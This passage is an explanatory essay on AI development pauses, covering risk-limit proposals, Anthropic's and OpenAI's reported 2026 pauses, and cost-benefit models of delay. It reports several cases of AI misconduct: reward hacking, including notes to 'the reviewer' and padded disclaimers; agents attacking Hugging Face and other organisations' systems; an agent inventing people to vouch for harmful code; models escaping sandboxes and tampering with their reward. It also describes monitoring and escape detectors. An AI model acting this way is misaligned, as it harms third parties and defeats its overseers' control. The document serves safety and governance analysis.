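All the triggers so far are proxies for what people actually care about, the chance of a disaster. The AI Futures Project thinks the best system would limit that chance directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how much risk each company would create over the coming period, and the government would require a weighted average of their estimates to stay below a maximum.

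A risk limit would let a developer with good safeguards move faster than a careless one with an equally capable model. Unlike a simple slowdown, it would also give companies a reason to take sensible steps such as withdrawing a model from use if they caught it trying to make its successor share its aims.

For example, the AI Futures Project suggests limiting the risk of disaster to roughly 1% per company per month. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the chance of at least one disaster would reach 40% after about 17 months. The project assumes that the United States, acting alone, could keep total risk close to that level while staying ahead of China, compared with 75% at full speed. It admits that its limit is "enormously high". By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

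Assessors cannot measure a 1% monthly risk of AI takeover the way engineers measure aircraft failures, because there is no record of past takeovers to count. The estimates would be judgements, companies would press assessors to lower them, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A limit on computation treats all companies alike and makes cheating easier to prove. The project therefore recommends starting with simpler rules and moving to risk estimates once competent assessors exist.

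### Who has to prove what?

When a test result is unclear and the company and its critics both have reasonable arguments, what happens next depends on who bears the burden of proof. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes placing it on the developer. The developer would have to publish the assumptions behind its safety tests and justify each one, and outside experts would review its reasons. Regulators could halt development if the tests revealed danger or if the justifications were inadequate.

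Concluding from test results that an existing model is not dangerous requires three main assumptions. Evaluators must assume that they have thought of every important way the model could cause harm, that any dangerous model could complete the test tasks, and that they have drawn out the model's full ability. The second assumption is easy to overlook. For example, evaluators might conclude that a model could not break into a bank because it cannot find new flaws in software, but it might get in by persuading an employee to share a password.

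Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse, but see no way to justify them at present for an AI acting on its own. If regulators applied the rule strictly, they would have to halt work on any system that might be capable of great harm by itself, however well it did in tests. For the most advanced models, this conditional rule would work much like an immediate ban.

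The invented example suggests that the burden of proof should depend on the risk before testing. If that risk is above the cut-off, the developer has to produce evidence of safety before it continues; otherwise, people who want a pause have to produce evidence of danger. The burden should therefore shift toward developers as models become more capable, and a company that has just seen its agents attack a third party's servers should carry more of it than one that hasn't.

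Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether AI development should continue by default. Lifland quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, which means that work continues until there is evidence of this. Lifland does not expect anyone to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, and would pause research as soon as possible.

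### Can a trigger come too late?

Evaluators can't test a model until it exists, and by then the developer may already have built what a pause was supposed to prevent. Someone could steal the weights, or the model could cause harm during training. Companies therefore watch for precursor capabilities, but how much warning they get depends partly on how often evaluators test.

Suppose a warning sign appears once a training run has used 10²⁵ operations, and the dangerous ability appears at 3 × 10²⁵. If evaluators test the model every time the number of operations doubles, at least one test will fall between those two points. If they wait for it to quadruple, they might test at 0.9 × 10²⁵, find nothing, and test again at 3.6 × 10²⁵, when the model is already dangerous. The run would also have to stop during each test, or the model could become dangerous while evaluators were still checking their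 results.

Nobody can predict how wide the real gap will be, so frequent tests and a low threshold reduce the problem without solving it. Shah proposed setting the trigger so low that missing the dangerous point would be very unlikely, for instance at ten passes on a set of tasks related to self-replication. A trigger that low would also cause more pauses over harmless models.

A rule that keeps new models out of AI research for some months gives evaluators more time before a model can influence its successors. It does not address theft of the model or its escape during training. Only a limit that takes effect before training begins covers those cases, and any such limit must rely on computation or forecasts.

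Governments can also act too late. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing would be good from roughly the point when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. But they warn that by the time everyone agrees this point has arrived, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones. Davidmanheim would stop all training now until rules are agreed.

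### When should work resume?

A developer that has paused after a failed test will usually change the model and test it again. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the standard for resuming might have to be higher than the original standard for continuing, with harder and more varied tests.

With the invented numbers, a model that fails the stronger test has a 67% chance of being dangerous. A later pass on an equally good test would lower this to 17%, a second pass to 2.2% and a third to 0.2%. The model would therefore need three passes to get below the 2% cut-off, whereas a model that had never failed would need only one. This calculation leaves out any benefit from the repairs, but it also assumes that the passes are independent. They won't be if the developer has trained the model on the kind of task it failed, so evaluators would need tests the developer has not seen.

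The evidence needed to end a pause depends on why it began. If the worry was misuse, better safeguards may be enough, even though the model is as capable as before. If evaluators could not rule out an ability, a better test might rule it out and end the pause without any change to the model. If the model misbehaved, the developer should be able to explain the cause, such as training that rewarded cheating, and show that the retrained model behaves well in new situations with the same incentive to misbehave.

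Who decides also matters. If each company decided for itself, Alaga and Schuett expect that the other companies would want to resume before the one whose model had failed. A joint vote might break competition law. An auditor or a regulator could decide for everyone, but would need room for judgement, because no list of tests will fit every case.

A pause would be hardest to end if it were over a model that might be able to take control. Hubinger would require the developer to understand the model well enough to rule out hidden aims, and Pachocki's milestone also concerns understanding and monitoring. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is, and that this is unlikely to change soon. If he is right, a pause that ends only when there is such evidence could last for years. One critic of Hubinger's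 essay wanted companies to acknowledge this in their policies before they had a model they were impatient to use.

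## What have developers done when their triggers were reached?

Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish a policy of stopping work if its safeguards fell behind its models. In September 2023 it sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. If a model showed certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic would not release it or train anything more powerful until it had the safeguards for the corresponding level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes this as a commitment to "pause the scaling" whenever the company's ability to scale "outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". Anthropic has since withdrawn that promise, but it and OpenAI both stopped parts of their work in 2026, usually because something had gone wrong.

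### How Anthropic's promise changed

The first policy relied on tests chosen in advance. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to argue that each model was far enough from a dangerous threshold, because fixed tests might miss a new danger or raise a false alarm. It also lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six. In its record of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had finished one round three days late and some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards.

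Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) explained that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave unclear results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Anthropic also thought that governments had acted slowly, that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, and that pausing while others continued could leave the field to less careful developers.

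Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises a delay in two situations:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, with "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
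- If there is "strong evidence" that all competitors who have or will soon have such models "are able to make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained", Anthropic will delay until it can "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors".

If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it but "will not necessarily delay".

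These conditions do not cover what may be the most likely case, in which Anthropic and two competitors are a few months apart and one of the competitors has weak safeguards. The policy would not require Anthropic to delay, however dangerous its own model is, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all its competitors are careful. Ortutay reports that Amodei describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart.

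Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps both conditions word for word. It also contains a clarification from April that in other cases Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment". The clarification confirms that Anthropic may pause in those cases, as it already could, but does not oblige it to do anything.

Anthropic changed its definition of "highly capable". In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July the threshold required either models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or a doubling in the rate of AI progress that was plausibly due in large part to automation. Ortutay reports that METR later found Anthropic improving its models at well-specified tasks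 about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI. This resembles the doubling in the July definition. But the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, rather than with the pace a year earlier, so people could still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research institute GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But it also raises the concern that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

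### Faults that Anthropic found during training

Anthropic interrupted its work twice in early 2026 because of problems in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes both cases.

In February, Anthropic staff noticed that during training, Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention one. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Both were signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing what its developers wanted. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the tasks that had taught it these habits.

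In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks and scoring programs it uses in training. The freeze lasted about a month and did not apply to training as a whole. Anthropic had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and it had found that some runs were accidentally training on the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. Staff rebuilt the system, found faults in more than 10% of the environments, and had to fix those before using them again.

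Around the same time, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It set each team strict criteria to meet before returning to its usual job, and most had met them by early summer. Anthropic's account does not list the criteria.

### OpenAI's pauses and Astra

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers if the models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which projects could safely resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its training systems.

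After a test result, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It further restricted Astra by pausing internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Eleven days later, many projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment research.

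OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. In a post on 18 August, OpenAI said it would first use smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, attributes the restart to new safety and security requirements that were in place by then. It does not specify how much evidence of alignment OpenAI had required, and neither post gives the date the hold began.

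*Path to Astra* includes test results for Astra. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol.

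These are large improvements, but they leave some doubt. Even 100 such tests without a violation would be compatible with a violation rate of about 3%, and Astra may have recognised a test based on a well-known incident. The held run was also meant for future versions of Astra, and tests of an existing model cannot show what further training will do to its successors.

On 1 September OpenAI also concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. In one expert-led test, Astra built an attack that escaped from a web browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. More testing had confirmed the dangerous capability, but OpenAI went ahead because it considered its safeguards sufficient. It limited the most advanced hacking features to selected users and has since released Astra models to the public. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access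 to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

The new monitoring uses detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the work if the alert is serious and they can't show within another 30 minutes that it is false. An hour is short compared with the days that agents spent attacking Hugging Face, but a fast intrusion could be over by then. OpenAI estimates that this continuous monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the models it covers.

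### Anthropic's pause after its own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left them connected.

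Five days later, AISI reported the incident after which it paused its own riskiest cyber tests. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to get the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code by inventing several people to vouch for it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

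Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it also stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. During the pause it built a program that detects attempts to escape a test, blocks them and alerts a person. It adapted the version used in training to avoid encouraging models to evade it. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time Anthropic disclosed the pause. Some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff could review them or install an updated detector.

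Anthropic was still investigating why the models had behaved this way. It suspected that faulty training environments had contributed, so it trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. Several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same simulations. The experiment shows that training on many faulty tasks can produce this behaviour, but not that such training caused the summer's incidents.

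Anthropic had therefore repaired the test environments and added monitoring before it could fully explain what its models had done. A few weeks later, it released Mythos 5.1, the successor to the model in AISI's report. According to eWeek, AISI did not get to test it before release.

### The November delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining from November to January. No incident prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models "than we had at that time".

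Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects that included alignment. Ortutay adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Anthropic held back the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. Customers could keep using its existing models, and other research continued.

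The AI Futures Project's forecasting model produced the estimate that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay. Lifland assumed that Anthropic would continue research and development during the six weeks. Staff could still improve existing models and find better training methods, so the run that starts in January might produce a better model than one that started in November.

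The same model predicts a larger effect from the 14-day waiting period, if Anthropic made it permanent. Lifland estimates that it would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, twice as long as it would delay the full automation of AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the model to estimate that the 14-day period would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

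All these figures depend on one group's assumptions about how much AI will speed up AI research, and Lifland warns that the waiting-period estimates are very uncertain. The figures also measure only time. Six weeks of security work could make a model safer even if the wait delayed dangerous capabilities by only two days.

Some critics thought Anthropic had offered far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström wants to stop the car, and thinks Amodei's proposals would slow it to about 85 km/h.

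### Did test results or incidents stop the work?

| Developer and date | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Faulty training environments | Changes to those environments | About a month | Rebuilt system and new checks |
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Better isolation and monitoring |
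| OpenAI, from 7 August | Astra's test results | Work with Astra that did not meet new security rules | Varied by project | Move to secure systems |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | The attack and Astra's test results | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No start date given | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic, summer | Its own incidents | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some environments | New detector and reviews |
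| Anthropic, November | Higher standard set by the company | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on safety |

Incidents did more than test scores to stop training. Astra's results are the clearest example of an evaluation serving as a trigger, and they mainly affected work that did not meet the new security rules. OpenAI's first account of the slowdown cited both the Hugging Face attack and Astra's results, but *Path to Astra* links the two-week pause to the attack.

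The distinction is blurry because the summer's incidents all happened during evaluations. The testers were measuring how well the models could hack, and they also learned that the models would attack systems outside the test, which a high score alone would not have shown.

The incidents also show how much a misconduct trigger depends on monitoring. Before July, Anthropic generally used automated tools to review only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the tests finished. It found its three incidents after a competitor disclosed one. In February, by contrast, staff watching a training run caught a problem early and lost only three days of training.

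Both companies ended their pauses after improving security and monitoring, not because they had ruled out a dangerous capability. OpenAI resumed even though it concluded that Astra was as capable as it had feared. Improving security and monitoring is a reasonable response to the risk of misuse, but it is less reassuring about misalignment, because monitoring can catch a model that misbehaves but does not remove the cause. OpenAI had some evidence that Astra's alignment had improved, and Anthropic had a plausible but unproven explanation for its incidents.

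### Could outsiders predict or check these decisions?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer's pauses a good first step. But he told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought the companies still lacked serious preventive controls and should use the extra time to build them.

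The Astra decision was the most predictable. OpenAI had published the first version of its framework in December 2023, so a reader could have expected the company to slow down if it could not rule out a Critical capability, but could not have learned from the framework which training runs would stop or for how long. Anthropic's delay in November was harder to foresee, because neither condition in its scaling policy seems to have applied, and the company acted on a standard it had recently set for itself.

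Outsiders also have to rely on the companies' own accounts for most of what happened. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models, in which case it would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham pause. That offers some protection, but only if there are employees who know what the company's computers are doing and are willing to speak.

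Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of its July incidents, under an agreement that Anthropic says will initially last eight weeks. The investigation covers how the models behaved, not whether training stopped. To check a pause, METR or another auditor would need records of what Anthropic's chips were doing and a clear definition of the work that was supposed to stop.

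## What does a pause gain, and what does it cost?

Even if every leading developer paused and auditors could confirm it, so that nobody lost ground to a rival, patients would wait longer for new medicines, incomes would grow more slowly, and safety researchers would not get newer models to study. Whether the pause was worth these losses would depend on how much safer AI was when work resumed.

The benefit of a pause would also depend on which work stopped. A pause gains only the time by which it postpones dangerous systems, and that can be far less than the length of the pause, as forecasters concluded about Anthropic's six-week delay.

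### What could people do with the time?

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. That year's models could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or hacking. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

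Events in 2026 support part of this. Researchers learned about misalignment from the Hugging Face inquiry and from Anthropic's experiment with faulty training tasks, and neither required a more capable model than the developers already had.

A one-year pause also helps more if the danger is close. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as the one in July could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If the danger is that close, a one-year pause would double or triple the time left to prepare, compared with adding 5% if it were 20 years away.

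Some of the work during a pause would be on security rather than alignment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that developers may have to slow down so that society has time to "harden" around new capabilities. Organisations could use existing models to find and repair flaws in their software while the best hacking tools stopped improving. Attackers would keep the tools they already had, so this would help only organisations that made the repairs.

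*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, also cites stronger oversight as a reason to want the option of buying time. Amodei adds that the public needs time to debate how society uses AI. These benefits are easier to predict than progress in alignment, because hearings and new laws take months or years but do not require a scientific discovery.

MIRI does not think a short pause would be enough. It argues that many problems in aligning superintelligence do not appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. Developers normally improve AI by failing and trying again, but a failure with superintelligence might leave nobody alive to try again. MIRI considers the odds of success "extraordinarily low" if anyone builds it within the next decade.

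The disagreement is largely about whether lessons from today's models will apply to much more capable ones. Researchers could spend a year learning how to train score-seeking out of current models, but they have no clear natural example of a lasting hidden goal to study. They can make artificial ones, as Anthropic did in 2024 when it trained a model to hide secret instructions from its testers. But a method that exposes a planted secret might miss one that arose by itself in a more capable system.

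### Would safety research stall?

Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would harm safety research by cutting it off from newer models. Before GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they mostly worked on theory and ran occasional small experiments. Belrose thought that they had learned very little from this work about aligning powerful AI, and that it had spread some misleading ideas. Large language models had since let them develop practical methods, such as training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Belrose expected a pause to bring on another "winter", in which plausible but false theories would survive because nobody could test them.

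Critics replied that teaching a model to behave well might not change its goals. They also pointed out that the failure of older theories did not show that the newer methods would work on far more capable systems. Some doubted that researchers needed larger models than they already had.

Belrose's claim that people learn more from capable systems has held up well, but it is now a weaker argument against a pause. A pause in 2023 would have left researchers with GPT-4 to study, whereas a pause now would leave them with models that can work for days, cooperate without permission and try to fool a grader.

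A pause would still deprive researchers of the next generation of models, and they would learn less from existing models as they used up the easier experiments. The loss would be smaller if, instead of banning training, the pause let developers train a new model but required them to study it before using it in their own research or releasing it.

### Would AI jump ahead when the pause ended?

Belrose also worried that a temporary pause would make progress more sudden afterwards, because unused hardware and ideas would accumulate in the meantime. Researchers call such a stockpile an overhang.

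Suppose that in a normal year the computation available for the largest training run grows fourfold and better methods make each unit of it three times as useful, so effective computation grows twelvefold. If a one-year pause stops large training runs but not chip production or research, developers can resume with a run that uses 12 times as much effective computation as their last one. They will then be where they would have been without the pause, but nobody will have seen the models in between.

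If work on better methods stops too, the first run afterwards is only four times as large, and the pause has delayed progress by about five months. A pause would gain the whole year only if it also stopped the chip supply from growing. A larger jump after the pause therefore means that the pause gained less time, but also that patients would wait less time for the benefits.

One critic of Belrose replied that nobody wanted a pause followed by no limits. The pause was supposed to give governments time to set up lasting regulation. A regulator could, for example, let each new run use at most twice the effective computation of the one before, with tests in between, so that a twelvefold increase would take four steps. This is a good answer if the limits survive the end of the pause, but companies with a year's worth of idle chips would have a strong reason to lobby against the limits.

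Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that during a pause, society would also miss the chance to learn from living with weaker systems. In an extreme case, a pause could last until people can run dangerous models on ordinary computers, and then nobody could control their use.

### How many lives would a year's delay cost?

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is even partly right, some people will die because of a pause.

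Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day, which is roughly 60 million a year, or some 0.7% of everyone alive. Let s be the share of these deaths that AI would have prevented. If a pause delays AI's benefits by a year, it costs 0.7% × s of present lives. Extinction would cost all of them. The delay therefore saves as many present lives as it costs if

fall in the chance of extinction = 0.7 percentage points × s.

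| Share of deaths AI would have prevented | Lives lost through a year's delay | Fall in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 million | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.35 points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.07 points |
| 1% | 600,000 | 0.007 points |

If a pause delays a drug's discovery and every later step by a year, people who would have been saved during that year will die. Because drugs take years to reach patients, these deaths would come long after the pause, but there would be just as many of them. There would be fewer if scientists could keep using existing models for medical research, since the pause would then delay only the discoveries that needed better models.

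Whether a year of safety work lowers the risk enough to justify a delay depends heavily on how large the risk is to begin with. Suppose each year's work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. If the risk starts at 10%, the first year lowers it by 1 point, which justifies the delay even if AI would have prevented every death that year. The next three years remove 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 points. The fifth would remove only 0.66, so it would be better to stop waiting after the fourth.

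In 2023 Belrose put the risk of extinction from an alignment failure at 1–2%. To make up for 60 million deaths, a one-year pause would have to remove 35% to 70% of that risk, or 3.5% to 7% if AI would have prevented only a tenth of those deaths. MIRI's research leaders put the risk above 90%, so for them a one-year pause would be worthwhile even if it removed only a hundredth of the risk. They could justify the next year, and many more after it, by the same reasoning. They object that nearly all the risk would remain after a short pause.

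Nobody knows how much a year of safety work would reduce the risk. The calculation shows only how large the reduction would have to be to justify a pause, and that reduction is fairly small for anyone who initially puts the risk at 10% or more.

### What does the sum leave out?

The largest omission is future people. Extinction would prevent every later generation from existing, whereas a year's delay would not. Suppose another 12 billion people would be born over the next century. If we counted their lives equally with those of the 8 billion people alive now, the break-even figure would fall from 0.7 to 0.3 points, and counting more centuries would lower it further. Some philosophers object that failing to create people is not a harm in the way that killing them is, and on their view the figure would stay at 0.7 points.

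The calculation also counts all deaths equally. Most people who die in a given year are old, and curing one disease might give them 10 more years, while the average person alive today has about 40 left. If we count years instead of lives, the break-even figure drops to about a quarter. It does not drop if AI could make old people young again, because then everyone would stand to lose a similar number of years.

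Possible gains in quality of life, however, weaken the case for a pause. If AI made every year of life 10% better, each person would lose the equivalent of a tenth of a year of life from a one-year delay. Extinction would take 40 years from the average person, so the pause would have to reduce the risk of extinction by a further 0.25 percentage points to make up for that loss.

Other catastrophes could push the result in either direction. AI might help prevent pandemics or nuclear war, so a pause would leave people facing those dangers for a year longer. If they carried a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction that AI would have removed, the break-even figure would rise by 0.1 percentage points. But a pause could also prevent AI disasters that kill fewer people or leave everyone alive but permanently powerless, and the calculation doesn't count those benefits.

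### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones approached the question through economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), AI raises growth from the usual 2% a year to 10% but brings some risk of extinction. Americans' behaviour suggests that they value a year of life at around $250,000, about six times what the average person consumes in a year. In Jones's simplest model, society should keep using AI as long as

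δ × v < g,

where δ is the yearly risk of extinction, v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption, and g is the growth rate. With v at 6 and g at 10%, the highest acceptable risk is about 1.7% a year.

As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to live for and less need for extra money. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. When γ is 2 or more, consumption can improve life only up to a limit, and people in rich countries are already fairly near it.

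At a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the best choice depends heavily on γ. If γ is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for consumption 55 times as high. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. At a 2% yearly risk, society should not run the AI at all, whether γ is 1 or 2.

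Jones's second model has a single risk, which people take at the moment they adopt the AI. These are the highest risks at which adopting it is better than never doing so:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10%, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption at once, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because people who already have plenty still gain from living longer. The case against delay therefore rests mainly on medical advances, unless extra consumption loses value much more slowly than Jones thinks plausible.

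These figures compare adopting AI now with never adopting it, so they aren't arguments against a pause, which is meant to end. Take the case where γ is 2, the death rate halves and the risk is 10%. Since 10% is well below 29%, adopting AI now is much better than never adopting it. But if we add a one-year wait to the same model, waiting is better still as long as it lowers the risk to less than about 9.5%. The break-even sum gives a similar figure if we use Jones's death rate of 1% a year and assume AI would prevent half of those deaths.

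Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can't be reduced any further. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to cover pauses. According to a correction in August 2025, a coding error had affected the results on the best length of a pause, and pausing was best in some cases once the error was fixed.

Jones's treatment of future people also assumes that AI must be developed now or never. When γ is 2 and AI brings unlimited consumption, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer. Those generations would lose very little from a temporary delay, since nearly all of them would be born after it ended.

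### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. He counts only the interests of people alive now, and begins with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then increases expected lifespan if

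(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%, so most of the tolerance for risk comes from the assumption that it can stop ageing.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety work reduces the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best delays:

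| Share of the risk removed each year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety work makes no progress, and it soon becomes unnecessary if that work succeeds quickly. The longest waits are justified when the risk is high and progress is slow but steady.

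Bostrom's condition for waiting is almost the same as the break-even sum. It is better to wait as long as

r × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁,

where p is the current risk, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. On the left is the extinction risk that waiting removes. On the right are the deaths that a successful launch would have prevented.

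Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m₀, at 2.5%, because a constant rate of one in 40 gives an average of 40 more years of life. The actual rate is only about 0.7%, since most people are young and will die much later. If safety work removes 10% of a 20% risk each year, the best delay in Bostrom's model is eight months. With a death rate of 0.7%, the same formula gives about 12 years. That is somewhat too long, because the people now alive would be ageing and safety work might slow down. But Bostrom's rate implies more than three times as many deaths in the first year of delay as there would actually be.

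In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety work speeds up once a system capable of general intelligence exists, because researchers can study it directly and use it to help them. In one scenario, safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the next twelve, then much more slowly. The best pause is about four months if the risk starts at 5%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%. Bostrom summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause before using it widely.

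This resembles Amodei's view that a pause is most useful once there is something worth studying. It also assumes researchers can study the system safely, because in Bostrom's model all the danger comes at launch. If a highly capable system could break out during an internal test, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, the best time to stop would be before building it, even though researchers would then learn less from each month of waiting.

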